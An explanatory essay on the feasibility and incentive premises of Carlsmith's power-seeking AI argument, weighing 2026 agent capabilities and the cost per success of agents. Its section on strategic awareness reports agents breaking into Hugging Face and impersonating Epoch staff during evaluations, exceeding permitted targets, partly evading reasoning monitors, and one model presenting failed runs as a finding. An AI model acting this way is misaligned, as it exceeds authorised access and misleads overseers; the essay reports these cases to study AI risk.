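# When powerful AI agents become affordable, and why many developers would build them

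## What counts as a powerful AI agent, and the argument about building one

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards an objective through a series of actions, choosing each one based on the results of the earlier ones. A chess program is a simple agent. A more useful one takes a request for software, writes the code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Much of the debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence concerns more powerful agents, able to do the scientific, commercial, political or military work through which people and organisations gain influence over the world.

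Any argument that such agents threaten humanity needs two claims that are not themselves about danger. One is that people will be able to build the agents at a price somebody can pay. The other is that there will be strong reasons to build them and put them to use. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made these the first two of six premises. By 2070, the argument runs:

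1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness ("APS systems", after the initials).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
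4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars or more.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Someone who expects powerful agents to be safe and enormously beneficial can easily accept the first two premises, and many people who invest in AI presumably do. Disagreement about danger begins with the third premise.

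In the opening premises, "financially feasible" means affordable for some actor willing to pay, even if expensive. Carlsmith also uses "incentives" more broadly than people ordinarily do. If people pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make one is out of flammable wood, then there are incentives in this sense to make flammable tables, even if every customer would happily take a fireproof one. Similarly, developers could have incentives to build agents even if nobody wants an agent as such, provided that agents are the cheapest way to provide something people do want.

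### How developers make and run these systems

The systems at issue are mostly machine-learning models. A developer sets up a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, then trains it by running an automatic procedure that changes the numbers little by little so that the model's outputs score better on some measure. The developer does not write out the rules that the model follows. In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge body of text. Later stages reward answers that people prefer, or success at set tasks.

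The measure used in training need not match what users want. Carlsmith gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its outputs suggested a fair knowledge of basic medicine, but users had trouble accessing that knowledge, partly because OpenAI had trained the model to predict text rather than to be helpful.

Running a trained model is called inference. The model takes in tokens and produces new ones, and each token uses some computing time. The developer pays for training once per model, but every use adds inference costs, and an agent that works on a problem for hours may process a great many tokens. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Customers use many frontier models by sending requests to computers that the developer or a partner controls, so the developer can cut off their access. Anyone can download the trained parameters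 of an open-weight model and run a copy, which the developer has no practical way to recall.

### The three properties

A system has advanced capability, in Carlsmith's sense, if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks which, when done at a high level, "grant significant power in today's world". Examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller ones working together. It must be able to automate the tasks more or less completely, so a tool that only makes a human strategist somewhat better doesn't qualify.

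Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A person does this when they plan a trip from New York to San Francisco and then take it. They have some idea of which actions lead to which outcomes, and they use it to choose actions whose outcomes rate well by some standard. For Carlsmith, a machine counts as an agentic planner if it comes close enough to this that an observer who knows its objectives and its model of the world can predict what it will do. The machine can use any internal method.

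A system that plans only after someone gives it a task still meets this requirement, and one whose only possible action is answering questions can too. The objective doesn't have to be permanent, far-reaching, or stored as a formula in the program.

To be strategically aware, a system must have a model of the world broad enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real environment. Carlsmith offers two test questions: what could the system bring about with more computing power, and what would happen if it resisted people's attempts to turn it off? A strategically aware planner could answer these about as well as a human can. It must also use that knowledge when it plans.

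Two older, simpler systems fall short of being powerful AI agents for different reasons. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature, and people loosely say it is "trying" to do so, but it does not plan because it has no model of the world with which to compare courses of action. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated leading human players at the board game Go, does plan, since it looks ahead through possible moves and picks those likely to win. But it models only the game, so it has no strategic awareness, and beating the best humans at Go gives no one much power.

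Carlsmith counts various self-driving cars as planners too, though he is somewhat unsure how they work. As of 2021, their planning seemed to combine short-range traffic predictions with a route-finder that had a rather limited model of the world. Neither would be enough to answer the question about being turned off.

A text model is a subtler case. Given the opening of a document that promises an excellent business plan, a system like GPT-3 may well write one. This is not agentic planning, because the model does not choose its words to bring about an outcome the plan would serve, and nothing further happens unless a person acts on the plan. Knowing more about the world would not by itself give the model strategic awareness either, because knowledge counts only if the model uses it in planning.

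The judgment applies to a particular system, however, and a developer can build a larger system around the same model. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's work with several programs, none of them an agent. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on the company's earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into jobs for further programs. Together, these programs make and carry out plans with the company's earnings as the objective. It is therefore often a mistake to ask whether a given model is an agent, because the answer depends on what its users have connected it to.

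### Why the bar is lower than artificial general intelligence

Many writers on the subject use the terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "human-level AI". Carlsmith avoids both as thresholds, partly because people define them so differently. "Human-level" can mean a machine that is in some general sense as intelligent as a person, a machine that can do anything a given person can do, or a state of technology in which machines perform roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. He prefers the last definition and offers it to readers who want something more precise, but he thinks AI could become dangerous before meeting it. For example, an agent that surpassed every human at hacking and political persuasion might be worth worrying about even if it could not fold laundry.

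The definition is meant to include any system that could plausibly matter, even if it also includes some that do not. Carlsmith acknowledges that some APS systems might pose little threat, alone or even in aggregate, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

The imprecision makes it hard to tell whether the first premise has come true. The number of tasks in "some set of tasks" is unspecified, so two people who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether a program qualifies if it finds software flaws better than any human expert but is mediocre at everything else. The power an agent gains from being good at a task can also change. An agent that trades or negotiates better than any human gives its first owner a large advantage, but a much smaller one once every competitor has such an agent. Carlsmith acknowledges that the premises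 are too loosely worded for a prediction market to settle.

Most published forecasts are also hard to apply to APS systems, because they concern other milestones, such as the automation of all human labour. Those milestones generally require more capability, so the forecast probability of reaching one by a given date can mostly serve as a minimum for the probability of APS-level capability by then. Such forecasts don't settle whether systems would have the other two properties, because a collection of specialised programs could in principle automate a great deal of work without being a strategically aware planner.

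### What deployment means

Carlsmith uses "deployment" to mean the point at which a system moves from development and testing into a position of real-world influence. The influence can be indirect, so a system that only gives advice counts as deployed once people follow that advice.

Treating deployment as a single point is a simplification, as Carlsmith says. OpenAI first gave GPT-3 to a limited group of users, then opened it more widely through an interface that the company still controlled. Some systems keep learning while in use, which further blurs the line between training and deployment. A company that uses an unreleased model to work on its own software has arguably deployed it too. Deployment may even happen without a decision, if a system escapes its test environment. Carlsmith calls this "unintentional deployment".

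The 2021 report first states the second premise as strong incentives "to build and deploy" APS systems, but where Carlsmith later assigns it a probability, the premise mentions only building. The probability therefore strictly applies to the weaker claim, since a laboratory could have good reason to build an agent and keep it under study. The gap is probably small in practice, because most of the reasons to build an APS system (profit, military advantage, cures for diseases) are also reasons to use it. But a developer can pause between building and deploying, and much of what could go right or wrong depends on what happens during that pause.

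### How likely, and by when

Carlsmith put the first premise at 65% and the second at 80%. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the 80% is the chance that strong incentives will exist if people can already build APS systems and somebody can afford to. Multiplying the two gives a 52% chance that both premises are true. Multiplying all six gave about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070. He raised that figure to more than 10% in May 2022 but did not publish new numbers for the separate premises.

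The remaining 20% on the second premise mainly reflects the possibility that planning and strategic awareness turn out not to be very useful and specialised programs do nearly all the work. The 65% is his own forecast, informed by research at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion. He can imagine going somewhat lower but considers anything under 10% "weirdly confident". He describes all these numbers as subjective and unstable.

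An appendix to the report allows a rough estimate of how much the second premise contributes to the rest of the argument. In it, Carlsmith restates the case in three steps and leaves incentives out. The probability that safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones then falls from 40% to 35%, because it now includes worlds where incentives are weak. For the two numbers to be consistent, the probability in those worlds must be about 15%. The inference is weak because these are round numbers, but a lower probability makes sense, since a flawed agent is less likely to look attractive where there is little demand for agents.

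Carlsmith lists several risks of arguing from a chain of conditional premises. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, so they may be too sceptical of the later ones. Reluctance to give any premise a very high probability also lowers the overall probability more as the number of premises grows. And the conclusion may come true even if a premise is false, for instance if someone with no strong incentive builds an APS system out of scientific curiosity.

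The choice of 2070 matters little to the argument. Carlsmith chose it as a reminder that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. A later date would raise the 65%, and an earlier one would lower it. The second premise hardly depends on the date, since it is about what people would want to do once powerful agents are feasible to build. But when the agents arrive does affect how useful present evidence is. If they arrive soon, today's companies, laws and training methods will still be roughly the ones in place when developers decide whether to build them, but if they arrive in the 2060s, very little of what anyone can observe now may still apply.

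Critics have challenged both premises. The philosopher David Thorstad briefly surveys their objections in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Some critics dispute the first premise on technological grounds, doubting that anyone could build systems this powerful by 2070. Others dispute the second on financial or political grounds, arguing that no actor with the means to build such systems will have strong incentives to do so. The two premises are linked because the cost of building an agent affects whose incentives matter. If only a handful of governments could ever afford a powerful agent, only their incentives would count. As agents become cheaper, more people's incentives matter, and Carlsmith expects those people to differ widely in caution and social responsibility.

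### The book version

A shorter version of the argument appeared in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an open-access collection from Oxford University Press. Carlsmith had already announced this version, cut to less than half the original length, in March 2023 in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, so the chapter is not a response to the AI systems of 2025, despite its publication date.

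The first two premises are worded differently in the chapter, but their content barely changes. In the version that Thorstad (2026) reproduces in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the first premise refers to "relevantly powerful and agentic AI systems", where the 2021 list named the three properties. The second states only that there will be strong incentives "to do so", which, read strictly, covers building such systems but not deploying them. However, the chapter still discusses the three properties, and its conclusion refers to agents that it will be feasible to "create and deploy". Alongside the claim about incentives, the conclusion adds that many actors will have those incentives, some of them much less responsible than others. The 2021 report made that point mainly under its fourth premise.

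## How far the AI agents of 2026 meet the definition

When Carlsmith wrote about APS systems in 2021, nobody had built one. As of December 2026, the best AI agents can improve on results in number theory that had stood for decades, and they can break into a hardened computer network without help. They also fail most of the ordinary freelance jobs researchers have given them. It is therefore unclear whether APS systems already exist, and the evidence is much stronger for some of the three properties than for others.

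### Mathematics and hacking

Carlsmith lists scientific research among the tasks at which beating the best humans confers power, and AI now produces new results in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced one of the company's 2026 models, included two proofs about the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. In the other proof, about unusually large gaps, Astra improved a term that had not changed in more than 80 years. The model also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a standard set of test problems in advanced mathematics.

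Work with the model went further on both prime-gap problems than any human had gone alone. But a tighter bound on prime gaps gives nobody influence over the world, so the proofs matter here mainly as a sign of what such a model might do in more practical sciences. OpenAI's own scores in biology are much lower, at 60.3% on the LifeSciBench test and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro.

Hacking is also on Carlsmith's list, and it is directly linked to power. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network, named Zero Energy, without deliberately adding any vulnerabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs that finished, at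 a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit what public users can do. Nobody was defending the network during the runs, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A perfect completion rate also does not show how the best human hackers would have done on the same network, and the definition depends on that comparison.

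The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, the earlier of the two Astra models, on tasks that include finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but solved none in the "elite" class. However, OpenAI reports that in expert-led assessments the same model, without safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choosing in hardened web browsers.

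### Ordinary paid work

The results are very different for the kind of work that people pay freelancers to do. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work a paid professional delivered. An agent receives the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

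When the benchmark came out, the best agent automated six projects (2.5%). By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 could automate 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

Part of the rise comes from a better setup for the agents. In the later round, they had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, though, so the best agents can probably do better than 15.8% now.

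The failures are often easy to see. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's model was much better than those from earlier AI models, but it had crudely rounded prongs that no professional would deliver. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a malformed block.

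Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested agents on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first full round, in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would use to judge an employee.

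A score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

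Still, the agents are clearly improving. In February, a researcher at Epoch tried to hand over his own job to AI, and it failed every task. Before the October round, Epoch had to drop a task that involved making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try and the staff have partly automated that step.

Results also depend heavily on who writes the test. The company Mercor works with professionals in each field to build tests from multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. The best score in its *APEX Benchmarks* is 75.5%, for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5. That score alone would suggest that professional work is nearly automated, while the Remote Labor Index alone would suggest that automation has barely begun.

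### Planning over longer tasks

For agentic planning, the most widely used evidence is the time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR collects software tasks and records or estimates how long each one takes a human expert. It then runs an agent on the tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. If *t* is the human time, the fitted probability of success is

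1 / (1 + e^(*b* log *t* − *a*)),

where METR picks the numbers *a* and *b* that best match the agent's results. The curve starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which it crosses 50%, which happens when *b* log *t* equals *a*. An agent with a horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert five hours. The agent itself may need only minutes.

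The horizon grew quickly in 2026. In January, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 led on METR's tasks with a horizon of about five hours, and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed in January that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

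Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. A working week is about 40 hours, the upper end of what Cotra had thought likely.

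The exact numbers are less reliable than the trend. METR has few very long tasks, and it has had to guess how long many of those take a person. By early 2026 the models were solving nearly all the tasks, which made them hard to tell apart. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found another problem. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty climbs steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

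Outside software, the measure may not work at all. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents do no worse on projects that took the professional longer. Agents still can't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

There is little doubt that the agents plan. To finish a week's worth of programming, an agent has to choose what to do first, notice when something has failed and change course. On Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute saw models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier tests. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, told Anthropic's newest public model to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*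 (Mollick, 2026) describes how the model screened 22 ideas, settled on a newsletter about upcoming park and water projects, read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues, and asked whether it could start sending records requests.

The AI agents of 2026 don't yet plan as well as the best people do. Mantell and Stewart report that in the strategy game Slay the Spire, top human players win an estimated 85% of games at the hardest setting, while the best AI model in Epoch's tests wins 20%. The agents still meet this part of the definition, because their planning is recognisable as planning and doesn't have to be superhuman.

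### Awareness of their own situation

Strategic awareness is harder to establish. Any current chatbot can sensibly answer Carlsmith's two test questions, about extra computing power and resisting shutdown, but its answers do not show that it uses this knowledge when it plans.

A model that recognises when people are evaluating it knows something about its position in the world: someone is watching it, the task may not be real, and its behaviour will affect a score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated the following month and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be seeking information about the scoring. They evidently knew that they were in an evaluation, and they treated access to somebody else's computers as a means of doing well in it.

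Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a smaller case from October, in which agents taking part in another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data. Impersonating an employee makes sense only as part of a plan that takes account of employees being allowed to do things that outsiders are not.

OpenAI has also tested whether its models can evade monitoring when told to. It found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. To evade monitoring even partly, a model must have some idea of what its overseers look for.

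In another test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This doesn't show that Astra is unable to work out what extra access would bring, because a system could work that out and still not take the access. Astra may also have stayed within its permission because it detected the test, in which case the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

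There is good evidence that agents can reason about permissions, overseers and scores, and act on that reasoning, but these are small, local forms of power. It is much less clear whether agents can judge as well as a person what would follow from controlling a company or losing access to a data centre, and whether they would use that judgment in a long plan.

### Why one system can do research mathematics and fail at freelance work

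These systems perform unevenly even within technical subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set the record for mathematics on Epoch's index of benchmark results but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The gap between their performance in mathematics and in freelance work is far larger and probably has several causes.

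A large reason for the difference is that some results are easier to check than others. A program can often verify a proof or run a piece of code, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of such problems and reward it for right answers. No program can yet reliably judge whether a client would accept a floor plan. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its projects and tuned it on older models, but the judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, when human evaluators had found 6.25%. To catch the fake bathroom picture, the judge would have had to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, and operating professional software is among the things current agents do worst. A developer who used such a judge in training would reward the model for some of its fakes.

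When work is easy to check, an agent can also make repeated attempts. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. A mathematician can discard a hundred failed proofs and keep the one that works, but a client normally wants one delivery, which a single serious flaw can ruin. If a project has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 35% of the time.

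Agents can also miss requirements that nobody has written down. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but found none of them itself.

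This unevenness makes Carlsmith's threshold hard to apply. If a single domain can make up the "set of tasks", the failures at ring design do not matter. Being able to animate an advertisement for a tree surgeon also confers very little power. But the freelance and office tests also measure judgment, attention to unstated requirements and the ability to notice one's own mistakes, all of which a system would need for business, political or military strategy. In those fields, too, nobody can check a plan by running a program.

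### Whether APS systems exist yet

The argument that the agents of 2026 meet the definition rests on hacking. Hacking is on Carlsmith's list of tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra did it from start to finish without human help, and the AI Security Institute says its results support OpenAI's rating of the model as "Critical" in cyber capability. The agents clearly plan, and they have shown at least some strategic awareness in real incidents. Mollick reaches a similar view using a different standard. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" that. His standard covers many more tasks than Carlsmith's but requires less skill at each, since the AI has to match most experts rather than the best ones.

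However, nobody has published a direct comparison between these models and the best human hackers on the same network, and GPT-6 Astra could not solve Irregular's elite challenges. Much of the power in hacking also depends on beating opponents who fight back, which is harder than breaking into a network that nobody is defending. The case is weaker still outside hacking. After a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Mollick stopped his business experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the company it had planned, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them poor value.

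The strongest models of late 2026 probably meet the definition as Carlsmith worded it, but only just, and only through hacking. They don't meet it for research as a whole, or for business, political or military strategy. A reader who thinks an APS system should be able to gain power in several of these ways can reasonably say that none exists yet. It would do most to settle the question if an agent beat a first-rate human team on a network with people defending it, and if an agent ran a business profitably for a year with nobody correcting its mistakes.

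## What it means for an agent to be affordable

Carlsmith's first premise requires powerful agents to be "financially feasible" only for some actor, but people who argue about the cost of AI often have a stricter test in mind, such as whether an agent can do a job for less than an employee's wage. There are at least four conditions that someone could mean:

1. Somebody knows how to build the agent.
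2. Somebody has the money to build it.
3. Running the agent costs less than its work is worth.
4. Running the agent costs less than paying a person to do the same work.

An agent can meet each of these conditions without meeting the next. Suppose researchers worked out how to train a powerful agent, but the training would cost more than the world economy produces in a year. The agent would be possible, but nobody could pay for it. A government might pay to train a cheaper agent, then find that it uses $500 of computing to write a report worth $50 to its readers. Running costs might later fall until the agent could translate a contract for $400, when the translation is worth $1,000 to the client. The agent would then be worth running, but a client who could hire a human translator for $200 would do that instead.

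Comparing an agent's cost with a person's wage can also mislead. An agent can cost less than a person and still cost more than the work is worth. And there is no wage to compare with for work that no person could do, such as analysing and blocking an attack on a computer network within a tenth of a second.

The first premise requires only that somebody can build the agent and pay for it. For the second premise, Carlsmith assumes that there are strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities in general, and asks only whether planning agents are the way to do it. That assumption holds only if the work is worth more than it costs to run the agent. How the agent's cost compares with wages mainly affects how many ordinary businesses would use agents, and so how much money the market provides to develop them.

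Building costs also stop affecting decisions once a model is trained. The developer has already spent that money, so the choice to run the model again depends only on running costs. A developer can therefore have good reason to deploy an agent even if it loses money on the agent overall.

### Tasks that AI could do and tasks worth giving to it

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), by a team based mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was an early attempt to measure how much of the work that AI could take over would be worth automating. The team studied computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, because its costs were relatively well understood. They picked out 420 tasks that a vision system might do, such as inspecting products for defects, from a US government database of almost 20,000 job tasks. They surveyed people who knew the jobs to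 find out how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated what it would cost to build a system that accurate and run it for five years, and compared this with what each firm pays people to do the task.

One study gives the example of a small bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their working time checking ingredients. A camera system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year. The study estimates that engineering alone would cost $1,765,000 to set up a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it.

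In US businesses outside farming, 36% of jobs included at least one task that a vision system might do, but only 8% included one that the employer would save money by automating. The tasks worth automating accounted for 23% of the pay for vision work.

The main obstacle was that most firms have too little of any one task to justify the cost of a system. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If data and computing were free and the firm needed only a small engineering team, the share for the whole economy would rise from 23% to 49%. If a single system could do each task for every firm in the country, the share would reach 88%. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that sharing on this scale would come soon, because firms guard their data and a supplier would have to persuade them one by one. *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary that some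 of the same researchers wrote for Brookings, describes an initial phase of significant disruption, followed by a slower phase that depends on new business models or much lower costs.

The study considered only systems that replace a person on a task entirely. A follow-up, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), modeled firms that could choose how accurate a system to buy and keep people for whatever it could not do. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so firms often do best to stop at partial automation, even when full automation is technically possible. The follow-up estimated that about 11% of pay for vision tasks was worth automating within individual firms, with most of the savings coming from partial automation.

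Neither percentage is a good guide to how much work general-purpose agents could profitably do. Both concern systems that have to be adapted to one task, and the 2024 study had to extrapolate costs beyond the accuracy levels in its data for about 40% of the tasks. A developer trains a general agent once and rents it to many customers, which is closer to one system serving the whole economy than to the bakery building its own. A customer who rents an agent pays mainly to run it and check its output.

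### The cost of one success

The price of one attempt understates what an agent costs, because some attempts fail and the customer pays for those too. A better measure is the cost per success, which is the expected spending to get one task done acceptably, including failed attempts and checking. Calculating it requires knowing how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The simplest answer comes from the philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Success then declines in the same way as a radioactive substance decays, and the agent's time horizon is its half-life. An agent with time horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

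2^(−*t*/*h*).

The agent completes half of the tasks that are as long as its horizon, a quarter of those twice as long, and an eighth of those three times as long. This is what we would expect if a long task were a series of small ones and the agent had to get every one right.

An agent that succeeds one time in four needs four attempts on average, as long as the attempts are independent. In general, it needs 2^(*t*/*h*). If *c* is the running cost for each hour the task would take a person, one attempt costs *ct*, and the cost per success is

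*ct* × 2^(*t*/*h*).

A person who earns *w* an hour costs *wt*. With free checking, the agent is cheaper as long as *c* × 2^(*t*/*h*) is less than *w*, which is true when

*t* < *h* log₂(*w*/*c*).

An agent with a four-hour horizon might cost $5 per task-hour and compete with a person who costs $120 an hour, the figure for a human software engineer in Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* The person costs 24 times as much per hour, so the break-even task length is 4 × log₂ 24, or about 18 hours. If checking each attempt costs another $60, the cost per success becomes (*ct* + 60) × 2^(*t*/*h*), and the break-even length falls to just under 15 hours.

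| Task length | Chance of success | Cost per success, free checking | Cost per success, $60 per check | Cost of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | $6 | $77 | $120 |
| 4 hours | 50% | $40 | $160 | $480 |
| 8 hours | 25% | $160 | $400 | $960 |
| 12 hours | 12.5% | $480 | $960 | $1,440 |
| 16 hours | 6.3% | $1,280 | $2,240 | $1,920 |
| 20 hours | 3.1% | $3,200 | $5,120 | $2,400 |

At the break-even length of 18 hours, the agent fails 23 times out of 24. No employer would wait through that many failures, but the break-even length is the same if the employer lets the agent try once and gives the job to a person if it fails. This is because an attempt is worth making whenever the chance of success times the wages saved is greater than the cost of the attempt.

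Lower prices raise the break-even length only slowly. Halving the running cost adds four hours to it. Doubling the time horizon doubles it, and the running cost would have to fall 24-fold, to about 21 cents per task-hour, to have the same effect. Svanberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in computer vision, where costs have to fall exponentially for the share of work worth automating to rise steadily.

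Checking limits the gains from cheap computing even more. With a $60 check on every attempt, break-even would stay below 22 hours even if the agent ran for free. The $60 also makes very short tasks unprofitable, because a person could do any task shorter than about 35 minutes for less. Longer work usually takes longer to check. If a reviewer needs a fifth of the time a person would take to do the task, checking adds $24 per task-hour, and break-even falls to about eight hours.

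An agent that costs more per success can still be the better one to use. On the 75 healthcare tasks in *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 completed 38 for $136, or $3.58 per success, and Opus 5.5 completed 43 for $354, or $8.23 per success. These figures leave out the cost of judging the results. Opus's five extra successes cost about $44 each, so it is the better choice only if a success is worth more than that. *UpBench* (2025) applies the same reasoning to human help. As tasks become more valuable, the best value shifts from an agent working alone to an agent with human help, and then to a person working alone.

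### Whether failure rates stay constant

Ord's model fits reasonably well near the time horizon. It predicts that the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. But the break-even calculation depends on tasks several times longer than the 50% horizon, where agents rarely succeed and there is much less data.

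Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, a standard way to model how long things last before they fail. The curve adds one number, *k*, to Ord's formula, making the probability of success 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*). The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, so that an agent that has survived the early stages is more likely to survive the next hour. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. These findings persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, 2026).

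*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another alternative, which treats an attempt more like a chess match than a process that can fail over time. The task's length serves as its rating. The simplest version gives a success probability of *h*/(*h* + *t*). This is a special case of the logistic curve that METR fits, and it makes the 80% horizon exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon.

For an agent with the same four-hour horizon, the same running cost and the same competing wage, the three curves give very different answers:

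| Model | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 40 hours | Break-even, free checking | Break-even, $60 per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 96% | 0.1% | 18 hours | 15 hours |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 88% | 6% | 51 hours | 44 hours |
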